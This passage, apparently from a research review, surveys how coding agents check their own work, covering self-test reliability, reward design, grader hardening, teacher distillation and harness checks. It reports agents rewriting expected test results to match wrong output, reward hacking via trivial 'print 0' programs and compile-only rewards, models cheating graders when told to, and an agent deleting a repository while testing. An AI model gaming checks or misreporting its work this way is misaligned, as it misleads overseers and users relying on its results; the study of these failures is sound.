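The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol stops too early. Claude Opus 5 ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, which matters because GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at extra-high. GPT-5.6 Sol also made 72% of its edits through short Python scripts, and one script can do the work of several actions. It spent 11.4% of its actions inspecting its own changes, compared with 4.6% for Claude Opus 5. That is roughly 1.5 inspections per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2 for Claude Opus 5, a much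 smaller gap than the one in total actions.

Effort also affects whether agents look over their changes before finishing. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 did this after its last edit in 12.7% of attempts at low effort and 66.8% at extra-high effort. Looking over the changes can catch a stray edit, but it doesn't involve running any code.

More activity doesn't reliably mean more success. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. In every pair, the two agents differed clearly in how many actions they took, what share of those actions they spent exploring the project, or how many times they ran tests.

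The study also labels an attempt "unverified termination" if the agent edited the program and no recognized test passed afterwards. The label is useful for comparing large numbers of trajectories, but it is a crude measure of whether agents settle for weak checks. It applies even if the agent reproduced the bug with its own script and saw it disappear after the edit, but not if the agent then ran one irrelevant test that passed.

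### Nearly every agent checks something

To judge an agent's check, researchers need to know whether the code was correct when the agent checked it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that measured over-checking, found a way to determine this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three language models read each trajectory and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. They could then compare the test results with those of the agent's first round of checks on the same solution.

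Luo and colleagues found that agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although the harness's standing prompt didn't tell them to. Many of these checks could still be weak, because they counted compiling, linting and even listing a file to see that it exists. They also counted a narrow check that succeeded as a pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's type checks would qualify under this definition too, so the figure is compatible with Canedo's results, which are based on a different count.

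Sometimes compiling is the right check. In one trajectory, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a proof language similar to Lean. It wrote a proof, compiled it, got an error, corrected one step and compiled it again. The task had already specified the theorem, so a successful compilation was strong evidence that the proof was right.

Across the ten models, the first round of checks exposed an error in 61.43% of wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed, 51.52% were correct. False alarms were less of a problem, since when a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. If anything, the 61.43% figure overstates how well the agents detected errors, because an error visible in the output counted as exposed even if the agent overlooked it at first.

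Before the check, 31.93% of solutions were correct, so the odds of correctness were 31.93/68.07 ≈ 0.47. Among solutions that passed, 51.52% were correct, so a pass raised the odds to 51.52/48.48 ≈ 1.06, multiplying them by about 2.3. The formula *s*/*m* gives the same result, since 90.25% of correct solutions and about 38.6% of wrong ones passed, and 90.25/38.6 ≈ 2.3. A pass on these checks is therefore stronger evidence than a pass on the hypothetical type check discussed earlier, which multiplied the odds by 1.1, but weaker than a pass on the hypothetical test suite, which multiplied them by 3.2.

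These inputs are averages over ten quite different models, so the result may not be right for any one of them. The same calculation for individual models gives values from 1.8 to 3.1.

| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions exposed | Passing solutions correct | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 3.1 |
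| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 2.1 |

The stronger models' checks caught a smaller share of their own mistakes, probably because these models make fewer obvious mistakes and the rest are harder to detect. A pass from a stronger model is still more trustworthy overall, because more of its solutions were correct to begin with. But the lower detection rate weakens the argument that better agents can rely on weaker checks, because that argument assumes their remaining mistakes are no harder to find.

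There is some noise in the labels. On 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, the three judging models' labels fully matched the human ones in 77% to 87% of cases. (The paper also proposes a training method, SCVD, for improving agents' checks.)

### When an agent's own tests pass

*FeatureArc* covers newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and examines the end of the work instead of the first complete solution. Ten agents built 73 software features in two to ten stages each, extending their own code from stage to stage. Hidden tests ran after each stage, but the agents never learned the results.

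The agents' last test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behavior. So in about 35% of all stages (0.738 × 0.473), an agent finished with a passing test and faulty code.

A passing self-test here multiplied the odds that the code was correct by only about 1.1. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful of the ten models, the final self-test result made almost no difference. Its code passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages that ended with a passing self-test and 68.1% of stages that ended with a failing one.

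In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to a problem that was unrelated to its change or older than it. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. But the agent had confirmed its explanation in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code it started from.

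An agent's own passing tests seem especially unreliable after an earlier mistake. When an agent had failed the previous stage's hidden tests but passed its own tests in the current stage, it passed the current stage's hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. The figures suggest a cause other than the agents' tests getting worse.

| Previous stage | All stages that pass the hidden tests | Stages that pass them when the self-test passed | A passing self-test multiplies the odds by |
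|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.11 |

A passing self-test was very weak evidence that the code was right, whether or not an earlier stage had failed. After a failure, though, the code was less likely to be right before the agent tested it, because it was built on faulty work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error, so they could not allow for it.

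A pass was worth 2.3 in one study and 1.1 in the other. The tasks and models differ, but timing probably explains part of the gap. Luo and colleagues examined the first round of checks, before any repairs. *FeatureArc* recorded the last test, and by then the agent had often edited its code until the tests passed. Nearly all code passes at that point, whether or not it is correct, just as nearly all of it builds once an agent has edited until it compiles.

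Self-tests can be useful even when their final pass is poor evidence that the solution is correct. In the terminal study, the share of correct solutions rose from 32% when the agent first had a complete solution to 57% when it finished. The agents' checks must have contributed to this increase, because they revealed errors that the agents then repaired, but by the end the checks could reveal little more.

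In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta report much lower failure rates in some conditions. In chains of 20 requests, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted work that failed hidden tests on 16% of requests, GPT-6 Astra on 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34%. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting failing work. But many failures came from building on earlier mistakes. When no earlier request was still failing, the ten agents passed the hidden tests on 91% to 97% of their next requests. When three or more were still failing, they passed on 61% to 83%.

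Recent agents can finish with faulty code in a few percent of tasks or in a third of them, depending on the benchmark and the code they start from. Starting code doesn't explain all of the difference. Success ranged from 52% to 84% even on the first stages of *FeatureArc*, before an agent could inherit any of its own mistakes. A single rate for "agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it comes from.

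### What the passing checks missed

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* reports what was wrong with the checks agents ran on finite element programs, which none of these rates show. Six models made 1,020 attempts in two harnesses and submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. Language models then read the trajectories of the wrong submissions and classified the weaknesses in their self-checks. A submission could have several weaknesses.

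| Weakness in the self-check | Wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It left out relevant shapes, loads, outputs or states | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tested a 3D solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape |
| It relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole method was right |
| It shared an error or untested assumption with the program | 71 (28.5%) | The program and the expected results both used a material parameter in the same wrong way |
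| The agent changed the test, or reinterpreted its result, to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its own wrong output |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | An untested edit made the program return an impossible negative strain |
| Its pass condition was too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | The test allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would pass |

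The two most common weaknesses, testing too few situations and checking too little about the results, occurred together in 137 submissions. For example, the bill splitter that loses a cent would pass a single test that splits €9.00 and only confirms that no two shares differ by more than a cent.

Agents checked their work in some way before all 249 submissions. This result means little for one harness, which refused any submission until the agent had run some code without an error. The other harness, OpenHands, had no such rule, but agents still did some check before all 103 of its wrong submissions.

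These percentages describe only wrong submissions. Agents may have tested their correct programs just as poorly, so the table can't show how much each weakness raises the risk of a fault. The classification also took some judgement. The three judging models assigned identical labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that writing good tests is a different skill from writing good code. Fifteen models wrote programs and, separately, tests for the same tasks. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one the researchers supplied. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both. The models couldn't run any code, so agents with tools may well write better tests. Still, a team that chooses a model by its coding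 scores may not get one that writes good tests.

### Confirmatory self-testing

An agent can run many tests and still leave its main assumption untested if it chooses only test cases that the assumption already covers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this confirmatory self-testing in *VerifierBench*.

One benchmark asks an agent to write a verifier, a program that judges whether other people's solutions to a task are valid. One task came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent's verifier rejected any fix that edited a file called `__init__.py`, though the task had no such restriction. The agent tested the verifier on an invalid fix and on a valid fix to a different file, `query.py`, and repaired several technical problems until the verifier judged both correctly. It didn't test a valid fix to `__init__.py`, so it never found out that the verifier would reject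 one.

More tests of the same sort wouldn't have exposed the restriction, because valid fixes to `query.py` would all have passed and the verifier could have rejected invalid fixes for the wrong reason.

Here the result was a false alarm, but the same habit leads to false passes when an agent tests its own program. An agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year might test isLeapYear on every year from 1901 to 2099. All 199 tests would pass, because that rule is correct for every year in the range. A single test on 1900 would expose the error, but an agent that overlooks the exception for century years has no particular reason to choose it.

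Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a verifier to something stated in the task, then testing a valid case that differs in a way the task allows. They haven't measured whether this works.

The 16 verifiers examined also can't show how common the problem is, because they were chosen for having wrongly rejected valid solutions. Eight of them showed this pattern. In the other eight cases, the agent had never seen its verifier accept a complete valid solution, and admitted this in its final message. Those cases count as honest reports of incomplete checking, and some of the agents had used up their allowed test runs.

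### Three failures behind a false pass

The figures so far mix three failures, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | What the calendar agent does | What would reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak a kind of check | Compiles the program and stops | A test that runs isLeapYear on 1900 |
| A weak test of the right kind | Tests isLeapYear on 2023 and 2024 only | Another input, such as 1900 |
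| The same misreading in code and test | Believes that 1900 was a leap year and writes a test that expects "true" | An expected result from another source, such as the task description or a date library |

Only the first row involves a choice between a build and a test. In the other two, the agent has written a unit test and can truthfully report that it passed. All three can count as settling if a better check was available and practical to run. For the misreading, a better check usually takes its expected results from a source other than the agent's own understanding.

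The best documented failure in recent agents is writing the right kind of test but making it too weak. This accounts for most of the weaknesses in the finite element study, where the most common was leaving out relevant cases. In *FeatureArc*, the hidden tests couldn't compile in 228 stages because of something the agent had done. In 61% of those stages, the cause was a mismatch such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. The agent's own build can't catch a missing function if nothing in the project calls it yet. A short test that called every function named in the specification would have caught many of these missing functions, since 44% of the missing names appeared in that stage's specification.

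Shared misreadings are also common, although their exact share is less certain. They affected 28.5% of the wrong finite element submissions. In *FeatureArc*, 239 stages failed the hidden tests even though the agent hadn't inherited a fault from the previous stage, had exercised every stated criterion and had finished with a passing test. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, so the share caused by misreadings alone must be lower.

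The agents could usually have avoided these mistakes by reading more carefully. In a sample of 60 such stages, none of the first failing expectations required a guess. The specifications stated the expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and in the other 14 it followed from the code the agent had started with. Checking the tests against the task takes little effort when the task already contains the needed information.

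Stopping at a build or type check seems to be the least common of the three failures in recent agents, at least on tasks that are easy to test. *FeatureArc* recorded the strongest check in each stage and had a label for "build only", but it gives no count for that label. Of about 2,630 stages, 73.8% ended with a passing test and another 14% with a failing one. In the remaining 12% or so, the agent ran no tests or the result was unclear. That share is a rough upper limit on build-only stages, since some of those agents will have tried out the program by hand. Canedo's much higher figures come from older models, most of them small or mid-sized.

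However, a subtler version of the problem may be widespread, in which agents run tests but choose a kind that is too weak for the task. For nine of the ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested, the most common cause of failure was breaking behavior that the request hadn't mentioned. Even an excellent test of the new feature can't detect that. Detecting it takes regression tests of everything the change could affect, and those may not exist for code the agent wrote a few requests earlier. The agent that rebuilt the data table made a related mistake when it decided that unit tests were enough and skipped the browser test.

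No study has yet measured how often recent agents run tests that are too narrow. But most already run some tests before they finish, so only telling them to "run the tests" would change little.

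## How training shapes an agent's checking

Recent agents nearly always check their work, but often with tests that are too weak for the task. Training may explain both habits and may also be a way to change them.

In reinforcement learning from test results, a model attempts the same task several times, and software runs hidden tests on each result. An attempt usually earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the group of attempts at that task.

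### What a check adds to the reward

The hidden tests grade only the finished code, so a self-check raises the reward only if it leads to a repair. The expected gain is

(chance that the work is wrong) × (chance that the check detects the fault) × (chance that the agent repairs it)

If these chances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, an agent earns an average reward of 0.7 by skipping the check and 0.79 by running it, a gain of 0.09. If training also deducts 0.1 for the extra steps, running the check earns 0.69, so the agent does better by skipping it. The numbers in this model are made up and don't describe how any company trains its agents. The model also ignores false alarms, which would lower the gain if the agent broke correct code in response.

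Some training methods do penalize extra steps. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward for a correct solution by a factor of at most 1 for each turn the model takes. (This is a different team from the one that studied agents acting on stored facts.) These turns are new attempts at a programming problem, not self-checks. But if a check and repair together took one extra turn under this rule, the check in the example would be worth running only if the factor was above 0.7/0.79, or about 0.89.

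On hard tasks, the gain can be larger than in the example. For GPT-5.5 in the terminal study by Luo and colleagues, the three chances were about 0.51, 0.50 and 0.75, so the gain is about 0.19, which would outweigh a penalty of 0.1 for checking. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time and the other two chances stayed the same, the gain would be about 0.02. The reward for checking therefore shrinks as a model gets better at its training tasks.

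The training reward also penalizes all failures equally. A wrong date in a toy calendar and a wrong interest payment at a bank both lose the agent one point. An agent could learn how much checking is worthwhile on its training tasks and then check too little where a fault would be far more harmful.

Finally, the gain depends on how much reward faulty work earns without repair. If it earns *f* on average, repairing it adds only 1 − *f*, and the gain in the example becomes 0.09 × (1 − *f*). If 40% of faulty work passed the hidden tests, the gain would fall to 0.054. Some rewards give partial credit by design, which also raises *f*.

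### Partial credit for compiling

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model with a graded reward. Later papers use similar reward scales, including *X-Coder* (2026) for competitive programming and *RLPF* (2026) for writing fast programs.

| Result | Le and colleagues | *X-Coder* | *RLPF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −1.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | −0.6 | 0 if it passes no test | 0.05 |
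| Runs but gives a wrong output | −0.3 | 5 × share of tests passed | 0.10 |
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 5 | Depends on performance |

Le and colleagues give a program that runs but fails its tests a reward 35% of the way from the worst to the best.

Partial credit helps most when nearly every attempt fails. If none of 16 attempts passes, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0. Every score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from these attempts under GRPO. If five of them compile and get partial credit for it, the model can at least learn to write code that compiles. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives credit for compiling because its models' early programs for graphics chips often don't compile. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) mentions programs that compute a value but never print it. An all-or-nothing reward gives these programs 0, although they need only a small fix.

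The effect of partial credit depends on what the training compares it with. Le and colleagues subtracted the reward of a baseline program that the model wrote for the same problem. If the baseline didn't compile (−1.0), a program that ran but failed a test (−0.3) scored −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7 and counted as progress. Training without this comparison hurt results more than any other variant they tried.

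Controlled experiments suggest that partial credit speeds up early learning more than it improves the final model. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with either an all-or-nothing reward or a reward based on the share of tests passed. One model learned faster at first with partial credit, but by the end it solved 40.9% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Another ended at 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. Switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward partway through training also made little difference.

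Their reason is that the share of tests passed poorly measures how close a program is to being correct. If the tests covered 400 consecutive years, a leap-year function that always returns false would be right about 303 of them and earn 76% of the reward without using its input. The version that only checks divisibility by 4 would earn 99%. A function that applies the correct rule but swaps true and false would earn nothing, although one small change would fix it.

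Wang and colleagues found a related problem in which easy tests dominate the reward because there are so many of them. For 53% of the problems in one training set, the model passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time before training began. They give more weight to tests the model rarely passes and less to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others, and they add a separate reward for passing every test. They report improvements of up to 8.83 percentage points, so partial credit can help if the tests are weighted well.

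### When partial credit makes stopping early attractive

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence in *Agnostics* that a partial reward can do harm. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua, a language with little public training data, and tried giving a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. On problems held out from the training collection, two runs with this reward solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without it. The models trained with the reward often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

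On a second benchmark, the partial-credit runs scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0%. That difference is less convincing, because two ordinary training runs with the same settings as the 23.0% model scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

Models drift towards trivial programs because these can earn more on average than serious attempts. Printing "0" always earns 0.2, while a serious attempt with a 5% chance of passing and a 40% chance of crashing earns an average of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16. A serious attempt earns more only if its chance of passing is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. Partial credit is therefore riskiest on hard problems, where a model also most needs it to start learning.

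Rewarding only compilation is worse. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a model trained to generate web apps, with a reward based on the compiler and a linter, reached a compile rate of about 74%, but its apps displayed a blank page. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested a compile-only reward on agents that edit code with tools. The compile rate rose quickly and then declined, while the share of repairs that both compiled and were correct stayed flat or fell slightly.

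Designers can use compiler feedback in the reward without making successful compilation a goal in itself. *CCrepairBench* (2025) makes the bonus for compiling depend on how a judge scores the meaning of the repair, so an agent shouldn't earn it by deleting the troublesome code. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for reducing the number of reported errors, but only as a supplement to the reward for completing the task. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), recommends basing the reward on the results of running the code whenever an oracle is available.

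Most of these experiments provide little direct evidence about self-checks, because the models wrote programs without tools and could not choose a check. The formula still applies to an agent that can run tests. Giving a reward of 0.2 for faulty code that builds would lower the gain from checking from 0.09 to 0.072.

### Four sources of reward

*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists three properties that a good reward for coding agents needs. It should be scalable (practical to use at the scale of training), faithful (reflecting what the user wants) and robust (staying accurate as a stronger model learns to exploit it). The team argues that most sources of reward have only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge can be scalable and faithful but is easier to exploit.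 Human experts are faithful and robust but can't grade as many attempts as training requires.

The team built a different reward for each of four kinds of task.

| Task | Source of the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing existing projects | Tests, with a quality filter and a monitor for shortcuts | Tasks solved without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | A judge that scores recordings of the page in use | A human-rated score rose from 78 to 84 |
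| Everyday work with users | Approval or complaints in users' replies | SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8% |
| Writing whole projects | An agent that inspects and tests the project | Training on approved projects scored 23.5, against 21.6 for a random sample of the same size |

The quality filter deals with tests that don't match their task. A judging agent explores each project and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. The team found instructions that relied on private chat messages and tests that expected a typo in the output. Such tests can penalize good checking, because an agent that compares its output with the instructions and corrects the spelling loses the reward if the hidden test expects the typo.

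The best version of the filter identified tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 81% against human labels. Despite the filter's errors, training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. The filter also flagged many of the tasks that the model never solved, so some of them were probably broken rather than hard.

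The monitor reads an agent's whole trajectory and reduces the reward when it detects a shortcut for passing the tests, such as finding the published fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate, which counts passes with and without shortcuts, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The monitor was also used to measure shortcuts, so a pass that relied on a shortcut it missed counts as an honest success.

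The agent that judged whole projects also relied on weak checks. At first it often read the code without running it. After the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested single functions, and it sometimes gave good scores to projects that couldn't start because of an import error. Adding end-to-end checks raised the share of tasks where it picked the best of several projects from 57.9% to 63.9%. Some of that gain may be noise, because another evaluator's accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs. But a model that learns from an evaluator like the first version can earn its reward with code that merely looks right, and careful checking would add little to that reward.

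### Hardening the hidden tests

Hidden tests that are easy to get around also weaken the incentive to check. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes an automatic way to repair the programs that grade agents. In an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks, models told to cheat found a way on 22%.

The repair first moves the grading into a separate environment that the agent can't alter. One model then looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another changes the grading to block them. The system accepts a change only after confirming that the tests are no weaker, known good solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The search then starts again on the repaired version.

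Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and then had three stronger models try to cheat.

| Model | Cheating succeeds | Cheating succeeds when the model can read the grading code | Ordinary attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
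| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

A weaker model can thus make tests much harder for a stronger one to cheat, with little harm to honest work. But a model that can read the grading code still cheats successfully in 40% to 63% of attempts.

These models were told to cheat, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat unprompted. Zeng and colleagues also measured the hardened tests, not a model trained on them. In the formula, hardening lowers *f* by removing some of the reward for faulty work. It may do less about honest mistakes. For example, a search for ways to cheat on the calendar task might never reveal that the hidden tests leave out century years.

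### Learning from a teacher's checks

Another approach shows the model what good checking looks like. To help agents detect and repair more of their own errors, Luo and colleagues devised Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD). It trains a smaller model, the student, with help from a stronger one, the teacher:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
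2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the same history. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The official tests grade the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, because the student won't have it later.
5. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's actions. The student's own part stays in the record as context, but the student doesn't learn to repeat it.

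The teacher was GLM-5.2 and the students were three Qwen3.5 models, each trained on about 7,500 examples. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same students on runs the teacher had carried out from start to finish, using the same tasks and number of examples. The table gives the share of tasks solved on a single attempt.

| Student | Terminal-Bench: before / whole runs / SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: before / whole runs / SCVD |
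|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% / 27.7% / 36.3% | 62.0% / 36.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% / 55.1% / 63.3% | 70.5% / 64.1% / 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% / 45.3% / 49.8% | 65.7% / 53.5% / 70.0% |

Students trained with SCVD scored 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench than the original students, and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than students trained to copy whole runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which was unlike the training tasks and used a different harness, copying whole runs lowered all three students' scores, one by almost 26 points. SCVD raised two students' scores and lowered the third's by about two points.

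Luo and colleagues argue that a student model that copies whole runs only gets examples of the teacher checking the teacher's own solutions, which have different faults from the student's. To test this, they trained the 9B student on continuations of solutions by different models. It did best with its own solutions (33.3%) and worst with the teacher's (29.2%). The results varied between runs, so they support the explanation only modestly. They also don't explain why copying whole runs did so much damage on SWE-bench Verified. SCVD trains on only part of each run, so it may simply have changed the student less.

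### Task success and the choice of check

SCVD raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 12.7 points, but that doesn't establish that the students chose better checks. About 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions, before any check on a finished solution could help. The other 7.2 came from what the students did after their first complete solution. Their repairs suggest more effective checking, but a student that detected the same faults and repaired more of them would produce the same gain.

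The students also took fewer turns and ran slightly fewer commands than before, but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. So they weren't succeeding by running more checks. They may have chosen better checks or reasoned more carefully about the results.

Luo and colleagues kept a training run if the final solution passed the official tests, regardless of what the teacher had checked. This is a weakness because a run would qualify even if the student's isLeapYear was already correct and the teacher only compiled it before finishing. The student would then learn that compiling was enough. Luo and colleagues say it remains an open question how to teach agents to build checks that give strong enough evidence.

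One alternative is to reward the checking itself. Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *RigorBench*, note that an ordinary benchmark gives the same score to an agent that reaches a fix by trial and error as to one that finds the cause and adds a test. Their scoring includes the share of features with tests and the number of assertions per test. These measures are useful descriptions but would make poor rewards. Five assertions per test are enough for full marks on density, so a test of isLeapYear on 2021 through 2025 gets full marks without checking a century year such as 1900. The evidence that a higher score means better code is also weak. Their own harness scored highest and completed the most work, but within each harness, the score didn't significantly predict which tasks succeeded.

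Training a model to write oracles is closer to the skill that agents need. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write specifications as executable conditions on a program's result. As the larger model trained, the share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 49.0% to 15.5%, and the share that met every stage of the reward rose from 18.4% to 45.0%. An agent with this skill could write a stronger test, but it would still have to recognize when a task needs one.

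A fairer test of whether training improves checking would hold the solutions fixed. Researchers could give a model the same correct and faulty programs before and after training, and count how many of each its checks reject. They could then vary the task, from correcting a comment to adding a rule for century years, and see whether the trained model adapts its checks to the task.

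## Instructions, completion gates and independent reviewers

Most teams that use coding agents can't retrain the models, but they can change the instructions and the harness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 designs for getting an agent's work checked. (This is a different team from the one that studied Lean translations.) The designs belong to four layers, which differ in when the harness steps in:

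- Initial instructions tell the agent to run what it changed the way a user would, read the output and fix any defects.
- Reminders repeat this request during the work, either after each edit or every third turn after the first edit, up to four times.
- Completion gates act when the agent tries to stop. Some ask it to reread or run its changes, and others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete.
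- Independent review brings in a second model, the critic, which starts in a fresh context, tests the work in the same environment and sends its objections back to the agent. The critic may not change the code.

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times per task and design. They also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as games and 3D scenes. Without knowing which was which, people compared each VisualBench result with one from the same model without the extra checking. The last column of the table gives the net preference for the design in percentage points.

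| Layer | Average gain, Terminal-Bench | Average gain, SWE-bench Verified | Range for single models, both benchmarks | Cost relative to no extra checking | VisualBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −8.3 to +12.6 | 0.93 to 1.08 | −3.2 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −4.6 to +14.9 | 0.85 to 1.12 | −3.2 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | −10.7 to +17.9 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject | +2.7 |
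| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | −3.4 to +20.7 | 1.00 to 1.25 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Many of the smaller gains could be chance. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on a seven-model average would be about 5 points on either coding benchmark, though reusing the same tasks probably makes it somewhat smaller. The gain from independent review is larger than that margin on Terminal-Bench and roughly equal to it on SWE-bench Verified, but the gains from most of the instructions and reminders are smaller. Nearly all the Terminal-Bench comparisons also share one baseline, so if that baseline scored low by chance, every design compared with it would look better than it is.

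The margin is even wider for a single model, so the ranges in the table mix real differences between models with noise. None of the seven models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a team that uses one of their models would have to run its own comparison.

### Edits without checks

Without extra checking, the agents rarely tested one edit before making the next. On Terminal-Bench, after a turn in which it edited a file, an agent ran a recognized checking command before its next edit or the end of the run only 6.2% to 13.6% of the time, depending on the model. The range rises to 7.3% to 16.5% if checks in the same turn as the edit also count.

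This is consistent with the terminal study by Luo, Wei and colleagues, where agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions, because an agent can make ten edits and test the result once. That may be sensible if the code can't run until all ten are in place. The count also covers only commands that the researchers' software recognized as checks. An agent that waits to test mainly loses information about which edit caused a failure.

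Reminders did change this. When a user message reminded agents to check their work after an edit, they ran a recognized check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. But agents can still run a check that doesn't cover everything the task requires. After a reminder on a typesetting task, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled but missed that it had made word substitutions the task didn't allow. DeepSeek V4-Flash, asked to speed up a database query, confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the running-time requirement.

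Checks can also damage the work. In one run with initial instructions, Qwen3.7-Max set up a repository that was supposed to publish web pages automatically, then deleted it and the publishing script to prepare for another test. It rebuilt the repository but failed the hidden tests, while the run without the instructions passed. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task after a completion gate because it left its test pages on the published branches. An instruction to test should therefore specify where to do it, such as in a copy of the project.

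### Why critics did better than gates

A gate that rejects the work gives the agent no information about the code, because the harness sends the rejection without checking anything. Every agent that tries to stop receives it, including those whose work is already correct. When the rejection was phrased as a user's message, agents then changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs that reached the gate. At the median, they took another 12 to 19 steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a gate that only asked them to inspect their changes.

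Sometimes that extra work helps. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to find dates in log lines containing a network address. After a rejection, it fixed its pattern, which had missed dates placed before the address. The best rejecting gate raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best critic, but the gate cost about 1.5 times as much as the baseline.

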